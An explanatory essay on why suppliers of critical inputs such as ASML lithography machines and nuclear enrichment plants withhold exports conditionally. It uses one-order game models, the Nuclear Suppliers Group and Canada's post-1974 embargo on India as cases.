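# Conditional export restraint by suppliers of critical inputs

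## Export restraint by suppliers, and what makes it conditional

Export restraint is a supplier's decision not to sell something it could sell, because of what the buyer might do with it. It matters most where only a few firms or states make something that a dangerous technology requires, such as the plants that enrich uranium or the machines that print circuits on advanced chips. One supplier's refusal usually holds a buyer back only if the other suppliers refuse too, so each has reason to ask what the others will do before it gives up a sale.

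In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, to ship its most advanced model to a customer in China for $150 million. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, US officials first looked for a way to block the sale directly. American rules at the time applied to a foreign-made machine only if US components made up more than 25 per cent of its value, and one source said a Commerce Department audit found that ASML's machine fell below that threshold. US officials then tried to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale. The two sides held at least four rounds of talks, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied Prime Minister Mark Rutte. When Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, he received an intelligence report on the possible consequences of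 China acquiring the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June. The Dutch government did not renew it, and ASML did not ship the machine. ASML never named the customer, but it was reportedly SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

The Dutch have barred such sales to China ever since, Hindustan Times reported in December 2026. Their refusal was enough by itself because no other firm made the machine. Most refusals are less decisive because another supplier can usually fill at least part of the order.

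### Unilateral, parallel and conditional restraint

A *critical input* is a good, service or technology that the buyer needs for the dangerous capability and cannot soon replace. A large market share does not make an input critical. According to Lin's guide to the chip supply chain, *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Japan had 88 per cent of the market for wafer handlers, which move silicon discs around a chip factory. But the technology is fairly simple, and firms in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China make them too. A buyer that Japan turned away could probably find another source or build one.

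*Unilateral restraint* means that a supplier withholds the input whatever other suppliers do. *Conditional restraint* means that it withholds the input only if, or only as long as, named other suppliers do the same. *Parallel restraint* means that several suppliers withhold the same input at the same time, each under its own law or policy, for whatever reason. An outsider who sees only that two suppliers are not selling cannot tell whether their restraint is unilateral or conditional. If both are acting unilaterally, one could resume selling without the other following, but if each is withholding only as long as the other does, one sale could end the arrangement.

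American restraint on chipmaking equipment began as unilateral and became parallel. In October 2022 the United States greatly expanded its controls on sales to China, ahead of its allies. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the United States then asked Japan and the Netherlands to overhaul their own rules, so that Dutch and Japanese firms would not supply what American firms no longer could. The three sets of rules never matched exactly.

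*Undercutting*, or selling a buyer what another supplier has withheld, can be legal. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 investigation by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that non-American toolmakers substantially increased their revenue from Chinese companies on US restriction lists while Washington tightened the rules on American toolmakers. The committee did not allege that anyone had broken Dutch or Japanese law. The revenue figures do not prove that foreign firms took the orders American firms lost, because American toolmakers' sales in China were also growing fast in those years, according to CSIS. The difference in the rules is clearer for maintenance. American toolmakers may not service equipment in China's most advanced chip factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change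 Chip Controls?*, a 2026 analysis of a bill in Congress that would press allies to match American controls.

*Free-riding* is continuing to sell while enjoying the security that other suppliers' restraint provides. It works best for a supplier whose sales are small. If a minor supplier fills a few of the orders that others refuse, the buyer still lacks enough of the input, and the supplier earns revenue while keeping most of the security. If it fills all of them, the restraint fails and the supplier loses that security.

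Conditional restraint resembles sanctions, which governments impose to punish conduct and can lift when that conduct changes. But restraint is meant to limit buyers' capabilities, and it can apply to friendly countries. According to *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries*, a December 2014 Congressional Research Service report, France did not share its enrichment technology even with Belgium, Italy and Spain, which part-owned the Eurodif enrichment plant in France. In practice, sanctions and restraint overlap because suppliers judge how dangerous a capability would be partly by the buyer's past conduct.

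Export restraint by a group of suppliers resembles a commercial cartel in structure. In both, members hold back supply, and each could earn more by selling while the others hold back. But a cartel restricts sales to raise the price, and a buyer who pays that price gets the goods. Suppliers who restrain exports for security reasons give up revenue, and the buyer cannot get the input by offering more.

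The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which first met in 1975, is the main body for coordinating nuclear exports. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear security, describes it in *Nuclear Suppliers Group* as a voluntary association of 48 governments with no formal means of making members comply. A treaty ban, by contrast, binds each party whatever others do. NSG members notify one another when they refuse to license certain exports, and they undertake not to approve such a sale without first consulting the member that refused it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) calls this a "no undercut policy", but a member that has consulted may still sell.

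### Enrichment and reprocessing plants

Two steps in the production and recycling of reactor fuel can also yield the explosive material for a nuclear weapon. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A plant can stop at low-enriched uranium, which fuels power reactors, or continue to highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb. Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and the plutonium can be used in certain reactors or in a weapon. According to a Congressional Research Service report, specialists widely regard obtaining such material as the hardest part of building a bomb, so a state that acquires either kind of plant may have overcome the main obstacle. According to the same report, no country in good standing with international inspectors, and with all its nuclear activities open to them, has used a declared plant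 to make weapons material. States such as India, Pakistan and North Korea obtained the technology secretly, or before the Nuclear Suppliers Group existed.

In 2014 commercial uranium enrichment took place in the United States, Russia, France, Japan, China and the three countries of the Urenco consortium (Britain, Germany and the Netherlands). Brazil and Iran also had plants, and Argentina was restarting one. Five countries reprocessed spent fuel commercially: France, Britain, Russia, Japan and India. These lists are more than a decade old, but they give an idea of how small the group is.

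The Congressional Research Service found no state that planned to transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology, although Russia, the United States, Urenco and Eurodif all sold enriched uranium abroad. Selling enriched uranium earns money without teaching the customer to make it. Russia's enrichment centre at Angarsk gives its foreign partners a share of the profits but no access to the technology, and those partners promise not to enrich uranium at home. World enrichment capacity also exceeded demand, so a newcomer had little commercial reason to build a plant. Sellers are therefore scarce partly for technical reasons and partly by choice.

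A supplier can lose its dominance. The United States and its agencies were the only source of enriched uranium outside the communist world until European plants opened in the late 1970s. By 2014 the American share of world enrichment capacity was 7 per cent, all of it in a plant that Urenco operated in New Mexico.

### Chipmaking tools

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. One machine deposits a thin film. Another, called a track, coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto that coating, an etching tool carves the pattern into the film beneath, and cleaning tools remove the debris. Inspection tools check for faults along the way. The factory repeats the cycle for each layer.

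Lithography largely determines how small a chip's features can be. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* confirms that only ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The next most advanced are immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of a longer wavelength and a film of water between lens and wafer. ASML makes most of these, and Nikon of Japan makes the rest. The Chinese firm SMEE has built a DUV scanner, but nobody had confirmed its use in production by April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

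The other steps have more suppliers, though not many more:

| Step | Leading suppliers | How many | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | 1 | TechInsights |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | 2 | Tom's Hardware |
| Older lithography | ASML, Nikon, Canon | 3 | House Select Committee on the CCP |
| Coating tracks | Tokyo Electron, Screen (96% together) | 2 | Lin |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Kokusai and a few others | 1 to 3 for each type of tool | Lin |
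| Dry etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron, Hitachi | 2 to 4 for each type of tool | Lin |
| Wet etching and cleaning | Screen, Tokyo Electron, Lam Research (88% together) | 3 | Lin |
| Inspection and process control | KLA, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | 3 | House Select Committee on the CCP |

Lin's shares are based on industry data from about 2021. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* announced that the underlying database now uses 2024 figures, so Lin's percentages give only a rough picture. ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA still lead the market in Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* (2026), and the House committee put their combined share at 80 to 85 per cent.

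Yole Group also names well over a hundred smaller companies, but a buyer's choice is much narrower than that, because an etching tool cannot do the work of a lithography machine. A chip factory needs every step, so a refusal at any one of them can stop production unless another supplier provides that tool. A buyer's choice therefore depends on how many suppliers there are at each step, and a supplier may itself depend on a single source. ASML buys its lenses and mirrors from one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, and has told investors that it could not carry on its business without them.

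China's position also varies by tool. The Chinese firm AMEC makes etching tools good enough for some of the work in advanced Taiwanese factories, but China has no proven substitute for an immersion DUV machine. An input that is critical now may not be critical in ten years. Chinese toolmakers' overall share of equipment sales in their home market has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein cited in Hindustan Times.

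### Firms and governments

"Supplier" can mean the firm that makes the input or the government that can forbid its export, and the two want different things. Firms want orders. Van Gerven reported in *ASML “highly unlikely” to obtain EUV export license to China* that, about a year after its licence lapsed, ASML would still have sold EUV machines to SMIC or other Chinese companies if the government had let it, although the firm expected enough demand elsewhere not to worry much. The House committee found that the five leading toolmakers received $38 billion in revenue from China in 2024, 39 per cent of their combined total. ASML has since become less dependent on China, which provided 19 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

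Governments, which grant the licences, have more to weigh than firms do. A sale brings jobs, tax and research money at home. If the buyer puts the input to military use, the harm falls on the security of the supplier's country and its allies, and does not appear in the firm's accounts. A government may also care about its relations with the buyer or, as the Dutch government did in 2019, with an ally that wants the sale stopped.

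Governments sometimes dispute which of them should decide on export licences. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licensing to two older models of immersion DUV machine. ASML said in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) that it would now apply to The Hague instead of Washington to export them. The dispute has continued. In late 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," the town where ASML has its headquarters.

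But firms do not always oppose controls on their trade. A toolmaker whose government has already barred it from selling loses the order either way, and is better off if its foreign rivals lose it too. The House committee made this case on behalf of American toolmakers when it called for allied firms to bear an equal share of the burden. A government that wants its allies to join its controls may find support in an industry that fought the original ones.

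Conditional restraint raises three problems: starting it, sustaining it, and allowing for suppliers of very different sizes. Suppliers that would all accept restraint together may never begin, because the first to refuse an order can lose it to a competitor and gain no security in return. Once they have begun, each new order gives them a reason to stop, and a supplier cannot always tell whether a rival has secretly filled one.

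Differences in supplier size complicate both. A *dominant supplier* is one whose sales largely determine what the buyer can achieve, and *fringe suppliers* are the smaller ones that sell alongside it. ASML has about 83 per cent of the lithography market. If it stopped selling immersion DUV machines to China, Chinese chipmakers would lose most of their supply whatever Nikon did. If only Nikon stopped, it would lose its Chinese orders and barely reduce China's supply.

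## Why one supplier's restraint depends on what the others do

The incentives are easiest to see when all the suppliers are alike and any one of them could meet the buyer's whole need, so differences in size come later.

### A model of one order

A buyer places a single order for a critical input. Each of n ≥ 2 suppliers decides whether to sell without knowing what the others have decided. The order carries a profit of π, which the suppliers willing to sell share equally. If none is willing, the buyer goes without. If any supplier sells, each supplier i suffers a harm hᵢ, measured in the same money as the profit. This harm does not depend on who made the sale, because the buyer gains the same capability either way. It can differ between suppliers, since a buyer's neighbour has more to fear than a country on another continent.

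Suppose first that at least one rival is going to sell. The buyer will get the input anyway, so supplier i suffers hᵢ whatever it does. With m rivals selling, it gets π/(m + 1) − hᵢ if it sells too and −hᵢ if it refuses, so it does better by selling.

Now suppose that every rival will refuse, so supplier i alone decides whether the buyer gets the input. Selling earns the supplier π − hᵢ and refusing earns it zero, so it has reason to refuse only if hᵢ is at least π.

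Game theorists call a set of choices an equilibrium if no party could do better by changing its own choice alone. Unless suppliers choose at random, this model has at most two:

- Everyone selling is always an equilibrium. A supplier that withdrew would lose its share, π/n, and prevent nothing.
- Everyone restraining is an equilibrium only if hᵢ is at least π for every supplier.

Partial restraint is unstable, because once any supplier sells, each one still holding back would gain by selling too. Adding suppliers does not change the second condition, but each new supplier might fail to meet it.

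### Three suppliers and a payment

Suppose the profit is 10 and the harms to three suppliers are 40, 12 and 6. If all three sell, each earns about 3.3, and they end up at −36.7, −8.7 and −2.7. If all three refuse, each ends up at zero, which is better even for the third supplier.

But the third supplier does better still by selling alone, since it earns 10 and suffers 6, for a net gain of 4. Once the other two expect it to sell, they have nothing left to protect by holding back, and selling recovers part of their loss. So all three sell, although the two with the most at stake were willing to hold back. Because the others sell as well, the third ends up at −2.7 instead of 4. It would hold back if it knew that the others would respond before it had earned much from its sale. Repeated orders can give them that chance, but a single order does not.

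If the first supplier offers the third more than 4 on condition that it refuses, the third prefers refusing to selling alone, and restraint by all three becomes an equilibrium. A payment just above 4 is small compared with the 36.7 the first supplier would otherwise lose. The second could afford it too, and each would rather the other paid. But that payment isn't enough if the third supplier expects exactly one of the others to sell, because its share of that sale is worth 5. The payment must exceed 5 to make refusal its best choice whatever the others do.

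In 1975, the United States used compensation of this kind to secure a French commitment to withdraw an offer of a reprocessing plant to South Korea, according to the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). It is hard to tell how much the compensation mattered, because Canada was also threatening to withhold its reactors from South Korea, and Washington was threatening to withhold funding for reactors it had already sold there.

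To compensate suppliers for restraint, Senator Abraham Ribicoff proposed that they divide the world reactor market among themselves, with the United States implicitly accepting a smaller share. His 1976 article is in a White House file, the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Nuclear Policy Statement* (1976). France and West Germany were offering enrichment and reprocessing plants as a "sweetener" to sell their reactors, while the American sweetener was cheap fuel. If the Europeans offered fuel instead of plants, they risked losing reactor orders to American firms.

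Any such scheme gives suppliers a reason to bluff. A supplier that would have refused the order anyway can claim that it plans to sell, and ask for money not to.

### Assurance games and prisoner's dilemmas

In an *assurance game*, each party prefers to cooperate if the others do, but not otherwise. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off cooperating. The one-order model can produce either, depending on how the harm compares with the profit. With two suppliers that suffer equal harm and a profit of 10, each supplier's result is as follows:

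| Harm to each | Neither sells | It sells alone | Both sell | Only the rival sells | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | −30 | −35 | −40 | Assurance game |
| 12 | 0 | −2 | −7 | −12 | Assurance game |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | −1 | −6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 1 | −4 | Neither: both prefer to sell |

With n suppliers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the harm is between π/n and π. If the harm is above π, it is an assurance game. If the harm is below π/n, the suppliers would rather all sell than all refuse.

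The two games need different remedies. Suppliers with harms of 12 only need to convince each other that they will refuse to sell. A supplier with a harm of 6 would sell even if it were certain of its rival's restraint, so it needs a payment or the threat of a penalty. A real group can contain both kinds of supplier, as in the example with harms of 40, 12 and 6.

### How much confidence restraint requires

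A supplier in an assurance game still has to guess what its rival will do. Let p be the probability that the rival refuses. If the supplier refuses too, it suffers the harm only when the rival sells, so on average it gets −(1 − p)h. If it sells, it suffers the harm for certain, but earns π when the rival refuses and π/2 when the rival sells. On average that is pπ + (1 − p)π/2 − h. Refusing is better when

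p > π / (2h − π)

For a supplier with a harm of 12 and a profit of 10, the threshold is 10/14, or 71 per cent. If the harm is 40 and the profit is still 10, the threshold is 10/70, or 14 per cent. If the harm equals the profit, the threshold is 100 per cent.

So a government can sincerely prefer joint restraint and still approve the sale. If its harm is 12 and it thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to refuse, it expects to do better by selling. The rival is making the same calculation, perhaps without knowing how much harm the first government expects. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which several people must each contribute to something they all want and each knows only their own costs. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, found several equilibria even when the participants started out alike, and the best of them was still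 inefficient.

The more suppliers there are, the more confident each must be that any given rival will refuse before it refuses too. If three suppliers decide independently, the one with a harm of 12 must think each of its two rivals is at least 84 per cent likely to refuse. For the supplier with a harm of 40, the required likelihood rises from 14 to 35 per cent.

### The weakest link

The security that restraint provides is a public good, because every supplier enjoys it whether or not it helped to provide it. Economists have usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions, so each person can shirk without losing much. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered two other rules. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone contributes. For example, if each landowner on a low island maintains a stretch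 of dyke, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. Hirshleifer showed that, compared with when contributions are summed, people underprovide the good much less under the weakest-link rule and more under the best-shot rule.

When a buyer needs only one seller, restraint follows the weakest-link rule. Each supplier contributes by refusing to sell and giving up the profit, but a single sale leaves everyone with no security. Any supplier can therefore undo the others' restraint, and none can free-ride on it.

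Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory on people and found the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule. That is encouraging for suppliers, but the participants moved in sequence, so later players could see whether the first had contributed. A government deciding on a licence often does not know what its rivals are offering.

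### When rivals can replace only part of an order

Suppliers are rarely interchangeable. A rival may have too little capacity, or its product may do only part of the job. The *replacement rate*, r, is the fraction of a withheld quantity that other suppliers provide instead. In the one-order model, r is 1 whenever any rival sells, while for ASML's EUV machines it is zero.

Between those extremes, a supplier's refusal leaves the buyer short by 1 − r of what it withheld. Suppose that the harm is proportional to the quantity the buyer gets, and that the supplier gives up a profit of π by refusing. Refusing pays if (1 − r)h is greater than π, or in other words if

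r < 1 − π/h

With a profit of 10 and a harm of 40, unilateral restraint is worthwhile as long as rivals replace less than 75 per cent of the withheld supply. With a harm of 12, the limit is about 17 per cent. With a harm of 6, restraint is not worthwhile even if rivals replace nothing. A supplier whose rivals would replace more than its limit will want them to promise restraint too, because each rival that withholds exports lowers the share replaced.

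The harm from an export is not always proportional to the quantity supplied. A chipmaker that gets half the machines it ordered can make fewer chips, but a state that obtains one reprocessing plant may have all it needs to separate plutonium for a bomb. If a replacement arrives five years late, the refusal has still delayed the buyer, and a replacement rate that counts only quantities leaves out that delay.

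### Buyers who play suppliers off against each other

Buyers can raise the replacement rate by encouraging rivals to bid, as Gheorghe describes in the nuclear trade of the 1950s. A supplier that fears losing a customer will offer a lower price, a better product or looser conditions of use. The buyer may not even need an auction, since a supplier negotiating alone with it knows that others are available.

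India was good at using competition between suppliers. In 1951 France agreed to work with it on a research reactor, and India let it be known that two other governments, which it didn't name, would probably cooperate as well. A British official worried that Britain was "running a bad third to the French and the Americans", and in 1955 Britain supplied the design of India's first research reactor. The design was better than the French one, and the terms gave India more control.

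India also used Cold War rivalry to bargain for nuclear supplies. In July 1955, while the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay, the head of India's nuclear programme, Homi Bhabha, accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials would neither confirm nor deny that they had reached an agreement there, and later volunteered details of what the Soviet Union could offer. According to Gheorghe, this got India better technology, finance and terms from the United States. American firms built India's first nuclear power stations and helped with its first reprocessing plant, which produced plutonium in 1964.

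The American response resembles the model's first case, in which a supplier that expects its rivals to sell decides to sell too. Washington had tried to keep nuclear technology to itself after 1945. Gheorghe writes that Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden had enough expertise to build their own reactors, and that they had few qualms about exporting because they believed the superpowers would deal with proliferation. They were free-riding on the superpowers, or trying to. In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, which offered nuclear assistance to states that promised not to build weapons.

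The model leaves out bargaining, and including it suggests that a buyer who bargains hard makes restraint easier. Suppose two suppliers bid against each other until their combined profit falls from 10 to 2. If both sell, each can then expect 1 instead of 5, while a supplier that sells alone still earns 10. The supplier with a harm of 12 now needs only 33 per cent confidence that its rival will refuse, not 71, because it gives up less by refusing if the rival sells. But Gheorghe argues that suppliers care more about market share than about profit, since a supplier without customers cannot pursue its other aims. If so, an order can be worth much more to them than the profit on it. The looser conditions that a buyer extracts also increase the harm a sale can do.

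### Canada's embargo on India

Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied it with heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor. Canada immediately suspended all nuclear cooperation. Ross Neil, a former Canadian non-proliferation officer, recounts in Huntley and Sasikumar's *Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2006) that Canada tried and failed to negotiate stricter agreements with India and Pakistan, and had ended cooperation with both by May 1976.

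The United States did not join Canada's boycott. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had admitted to the Canadian foreign minister in June 1974 that American safeguards on India were "lousy", according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Indian Nuclear Explosion'* (1974). But the United States went on supplying enriched uranium for two power reactors at Tarapur. Ribicoff wrote that observers had expected the boycott to be temporary for that reason, and that Canada surprised them by continuing it. He called Canada the first nuclear supplier to put itself at a commercial disadvantage in this way.

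In December 1976 Canada went further and announced that it would sign new contracts only with countries that had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty or accepted international inspection of all their nuclear activities. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises were exempt. In a speech reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Canada Regarding Its New Nuclear Export Policy* (1977), the minister acknowledged that the policy could not be fully effective unless other suppliers adopted it, and regretted that they had not yet agreed to. Canada was nevertheless "prepared to accept the commercial consequences of being clearly ahead of other suppliers".

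The one-order model does not predict this unilateral restraint. The restraint may be partly explained by American fuel being a poor substitute for what Canada had been selling. India's Canadian-designed CANDU reactors use heavy water and natural uranium, while the Tarapur reactors, which used American fuel, ran on enriched uranium. So the replacement rate may have been well below 1.

Canada also did not want to be the one selling. The minister spoke of public opinion and of avoiding any Canadian contribution to the spread of nuclear weapons. The model can include this as a second cost, c, which a supplier bears only if it makes the sale itself. When one rival is already selling, a supplier that joins in gains π/2 − c, and it suffers the harm whether or not it joins. With a profit of 10, a supplier with c above 5 refuses even though the buyer will get the input. Refusing is not irrational,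 even though it loses the supplier money and may achieve nothing.

Canada's position in talks with Britain about the proposed suppliers' club depended on whether France would take part, according to NonPro Archive's *Pages 18-21 from FCO 66751* (2023). Canada could withhold its own reactors from India without other suppliers' cooperation, but a club without France would have left a major exporter free to undercut its members.

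The results of the embargo are disputed. India copied the Canadian design without permission and had built 11 more such plants by 2005, none of them open to international inspectors. Critics said that isolation had made India self-sufficient and left the Canadian-supplied reactors dangerous to run, but some Canadian officials took India's continuing need for foreign technology as evidence that isolation was working. Canada waited 16 years for the Nuclear Suppliers Group to adopt full inspection as a condition of supply, which it did in 1992. Ronald Stansfield, a Canadian official writing in the same collection, calls this Canada's standard. Neil Joeck, an American contributor, credits pressure from the United States, which had written a similar rule into law in 1978. Canada agreed to let companies sell nuclear fuel to India again in 2010, and the two governments settled the details in 2012,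 according to Physics Today's *Canada finalizes deal to allow nuclear fuel exports to India* (2012).

### Disagreement about the harm

The model treats each supplier's harm as known, but in practice governments have to estimate it, and their estimates for the same sale can differ widely. France and West Germany, which were selling plants to Pakistan and Brazil, maintained that international inspection would stop the buyers from misusing them. Ribicoff thought this far too optimistic, and cited experts who doubted that inspectors could detect a diversion before the buyer had made a weapon. Sarkar (2018) adds that nuclear exports were lucrative for France and West Germany, which often opposed American efforts to tighten controls. It is difficult to separate their confidence in inspections from their commercial interest, because a government that wants a sale has a motive to believe that inspections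 will work.

The harm can also depend on who sells, contrary to the model's assumption. Gheorghe found that Washington and Moscow each wanted to supply India partly because each feared the other would do too little to stop India from developing weapons. A supplier that attaches strict conditions may reduce the danger by winning the order. But any supplier that wants the business can make this argument, and it failed in India, where American-designed reprocessing technology helped produce the plutonium for the 1974 explosion.

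When suppliers disagree about the harm, one can try to persuade another with evidence instead of paying it to hold back, as the United States did with its intelligence report to the Dutch prime minister in 2019. Such evidence is less persuasive when it comes from a competitor. In 1976 American exports made up about 70 per cent of the world nuclear market, and Ribicoff warned that other suppliers would keep suspecting the United States of using non-proliferation to protect its market share unless it offered to give up some of that share.

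## How a conditional commitment is written, and why it may never start

Suppose a government announces that it will not export enrichment plants as long as other suppliers show similar restraint. A minister who wanted to sell one the following year could evade that commitment in several ways. A conditional commitment holds only if it specifies five terms: whose conduct counts, what they must do, how to judge whether their controls are equivalent, who establishes the facts, and what happens when the condition fails.

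### The five terms

"Other suppliers" could mean every country able to build such a plant, or only the main ones. If it means every country, one sale by a minor exporter releases everybody from the commitment. If it means only a few, a large exporter outside the list can take the orders without triggering the condition. Any fixed list also goes out of date, because a country that cannot build these plants today may be selling them in ten years.

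"Restraint" could mean refusing to sell, or selling only to buyers who accept inspection. It may or may not cover spare parts, repairs, training and previously signed contracts. A promise about sales alone would leave out servicing, where American chip-tool firms already face stricter rules than their Dutch and Japanese competitors.

"Similar" is harder still, because governments rarely write identical rules. One may ban a machine outright while another requires a licence and refuses most applications. A supplier can easily compare the legal texts but will learn little from them about how officials apply the rules. Shipment data is more informative, but firms and governments keep much of it confidential. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress on allied chip controls, has its own equivalence test.

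The announcement also leaves open who decides whether a rival has sold. If each supplier decides for itself, one that wants an order can cite a rumour as grounds for selling. A supplier with good evidence may be unwilling to show it if it came from spies. A joint body could settle such disputes, but governments would have to open their licensing files to it.

Finally, a breach could end the commitment for everyone, allow the others to match that one sale, or require them to talk first. If any breach ends the commitment, suppliers that value it have a reason to overlook small ones. But a commitment isn't conditional if a breach has no consequence. DFAT's *Australia and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a collection of documents from the Australian foreign ministry, includes the treaty's procedure for leaving. A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised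 its supreme interests, but it must explain those events and give three months' notice. Each party judges for itself whether its reasons are good enough, though the notice period gives the others time to change its mind or prepare.

### Binding promises in the one-order model

Suppose that, before the buyer places its order, each of the n suppliers may sign a perfectly worded, binding promise to refuse to sell if all the others sign too. The buyer goes without if all of them sign, but if even one declines, the promises lapse and everyone sells.

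A supplier whose rivals have all signed can sign too and get zero, or decline and get π/n − hᵢ. So signing pays when

hᵢ ≥ π/n

The promise lowers the minimum harm required, which was π, because a supplier that declines can no longer sell alone. With a profit of 10 and three suppliers, the threshold falls from 10 to 3.3. The table uses the three suppliers from the earlier example and adds, for comparison, a fourth with a harm of 2 that might replace one of them.

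| Harm | All sell | It sells alone | All refuse | Refuses without a binding promise, if the others do | Signs a binding promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −36.7 | −30 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | −8.7 | −2 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | −2.7 | 4 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1.3 | 8 | 0 | No | No |

The supplier with a harm of 6, which previously needed a payment of more than 4, now signs without one. The supplier with a harm of 2 still needs a payment, but 1.3 is now enough, down from 8.

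Signing also requires much less trust. The supplier with a harm of 12 no longer has to believe that each rival is at least 84 per cent likely to refuse, because it can never end up refusing alone. The supplier gains if everyone signs, and sells as it would have anyway if a rival declines.

But all this depends on the promise being binding. Once everyone has signed, the supplier with a harm of 6 would still gain 4 by breaking its word, so it must expect a penalty larger than 4. The suppliers with harms of 40 and 12 need no penalty. A government can write its promise into national law, but it can usually change the law later.

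### Conditional offers in the laboratory

*Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) reports an experiment in which 44 students in Zurich played in groups of four, each starting with 20 tokens. Each token a student kept was worth one point, while each token put in a common pot gave every member of the group 0.4 points. A student earned most by keeping everything, but each would get 32 points if all four gave everything, compared with 20 if all four kept everything.

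The students first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would give. Then each filled in a table with what they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three. A random draw picked one member of each group whose table would count, so either answer could cost real money. Half the students gave more when the others gave more, though typically somewhat less than the others' average. About 30 per cent gave nothing, regardless of what the others gave. Most of the rest gave more as the others' average rose, up to a point, and then gave less.

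If suppliers were like these students, a random group of four would have about a 76 per cent chance of including at least one who never contributed. A single such supplier is enough to defeat restraint when any seller can fill the whole order.

Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision in Dynamic Settings*, studied a rule closer to the signing model. Each person chooses a number and offers to contribute if at least that many people contribute in total. The rule then finds the largest group whose conditions are all satisfied. In their experiments, people contributed more under this rule than under ordinary voluntary contribution.

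These results are weak evidence about states. The students played for small sums of their own money, knew exactly what each outcome was worth, and could not break a promise because the experimenter carried it out. A government has to estimate the harm, satisfy its own exporters and trust foreign officials it cannot watch. It also deals with the same few suppliers for decades, which may make it more cooperative than a student in a single anonymous game. The experiments do show that conditional offers can raise cooperation when someone else enforces them, but suppliers usually lack that enforcement.

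### Why each supplier may wait

Even with binding promises, there is an equilibrium in which nobody signs. If the others won't sign, a supplier gains nothing by signing, because its signature alone changes nothing.

In the model, a supplier also loses nothing by signing a promise that never takes effect. In practice, signing may offend a customer, anger an industry at home or weaken a government's position in later bargaining. Suppose signing lowers a supplier's payoff by 1 whether or not the promise takes effect. The supplier with a harm of 6 gains about 2.7 if everyone signs, so it will sign only if it thinks there is at least a 37.5 per cent chance that everyone will. For the supplier with a harm of 12, the threshold is about 12 per cent. Suppliers that doubt the others will sign may all wait for one another to go first.

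The deadlock is worse when a buyer has already placed an order and the first supplier to act has to refuse it before the others have promised anything. Canada did this after 1974 and accepted the commercial loss, but most suppliers would rather not.

One remedy is for all the governments to declare their commitments on the same day, after negotiators have settled the text. No government then has to commit itself publicly before the others, but all of them must wait for the slowest one.

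A commitment can also include an entry-into-force threshold, which lets governments sign when they are ready but does not bind them until enough others have joined. Signing early then carries little risk and may encourage others to sign. But the commitment does not restrict exports for orders that arrive before the threshold is met.

A supplier that has to act at once can announce a short pause and renew it only if others follow, much as the G8 countries did with yearly pauses on enrichment and reprocessing transfers. Suppose there is one order a year and the supplier's share of each is worth 3.3 in profit. A five-year promise that nobody joins costs it about 16.7, while a one-year pause costs 3.3. But each renewal can fail, and if each has a 90 per cent chance of success, the pause has only about a 66 per cent chance of lasting five years.

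### When fewer than all the suppliers are enough

Waiting for every supplier gives each one a veto. Whether the others can safely go ahead depends on how much of the order the outsiders can fill. Call that share s, and suppose that profit and harm are both proportional to the quantity sold. If all n suppliers would otherwise have sold equal amounts, each signatory gives up π/n and reduces its harm from h to sh. It gains if

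s < 1 − π/(nh)

In the one-order model s is 1, so only full participation works. Suppose instead that the supplier with a harm of 6 can fill only half the order. If the other two refuse to sell while it still sells, they end up at −20 and −6. That is better than the −36.7 and −8.7 they get when everyone sells, so a threshold of two signatures is enough for them.

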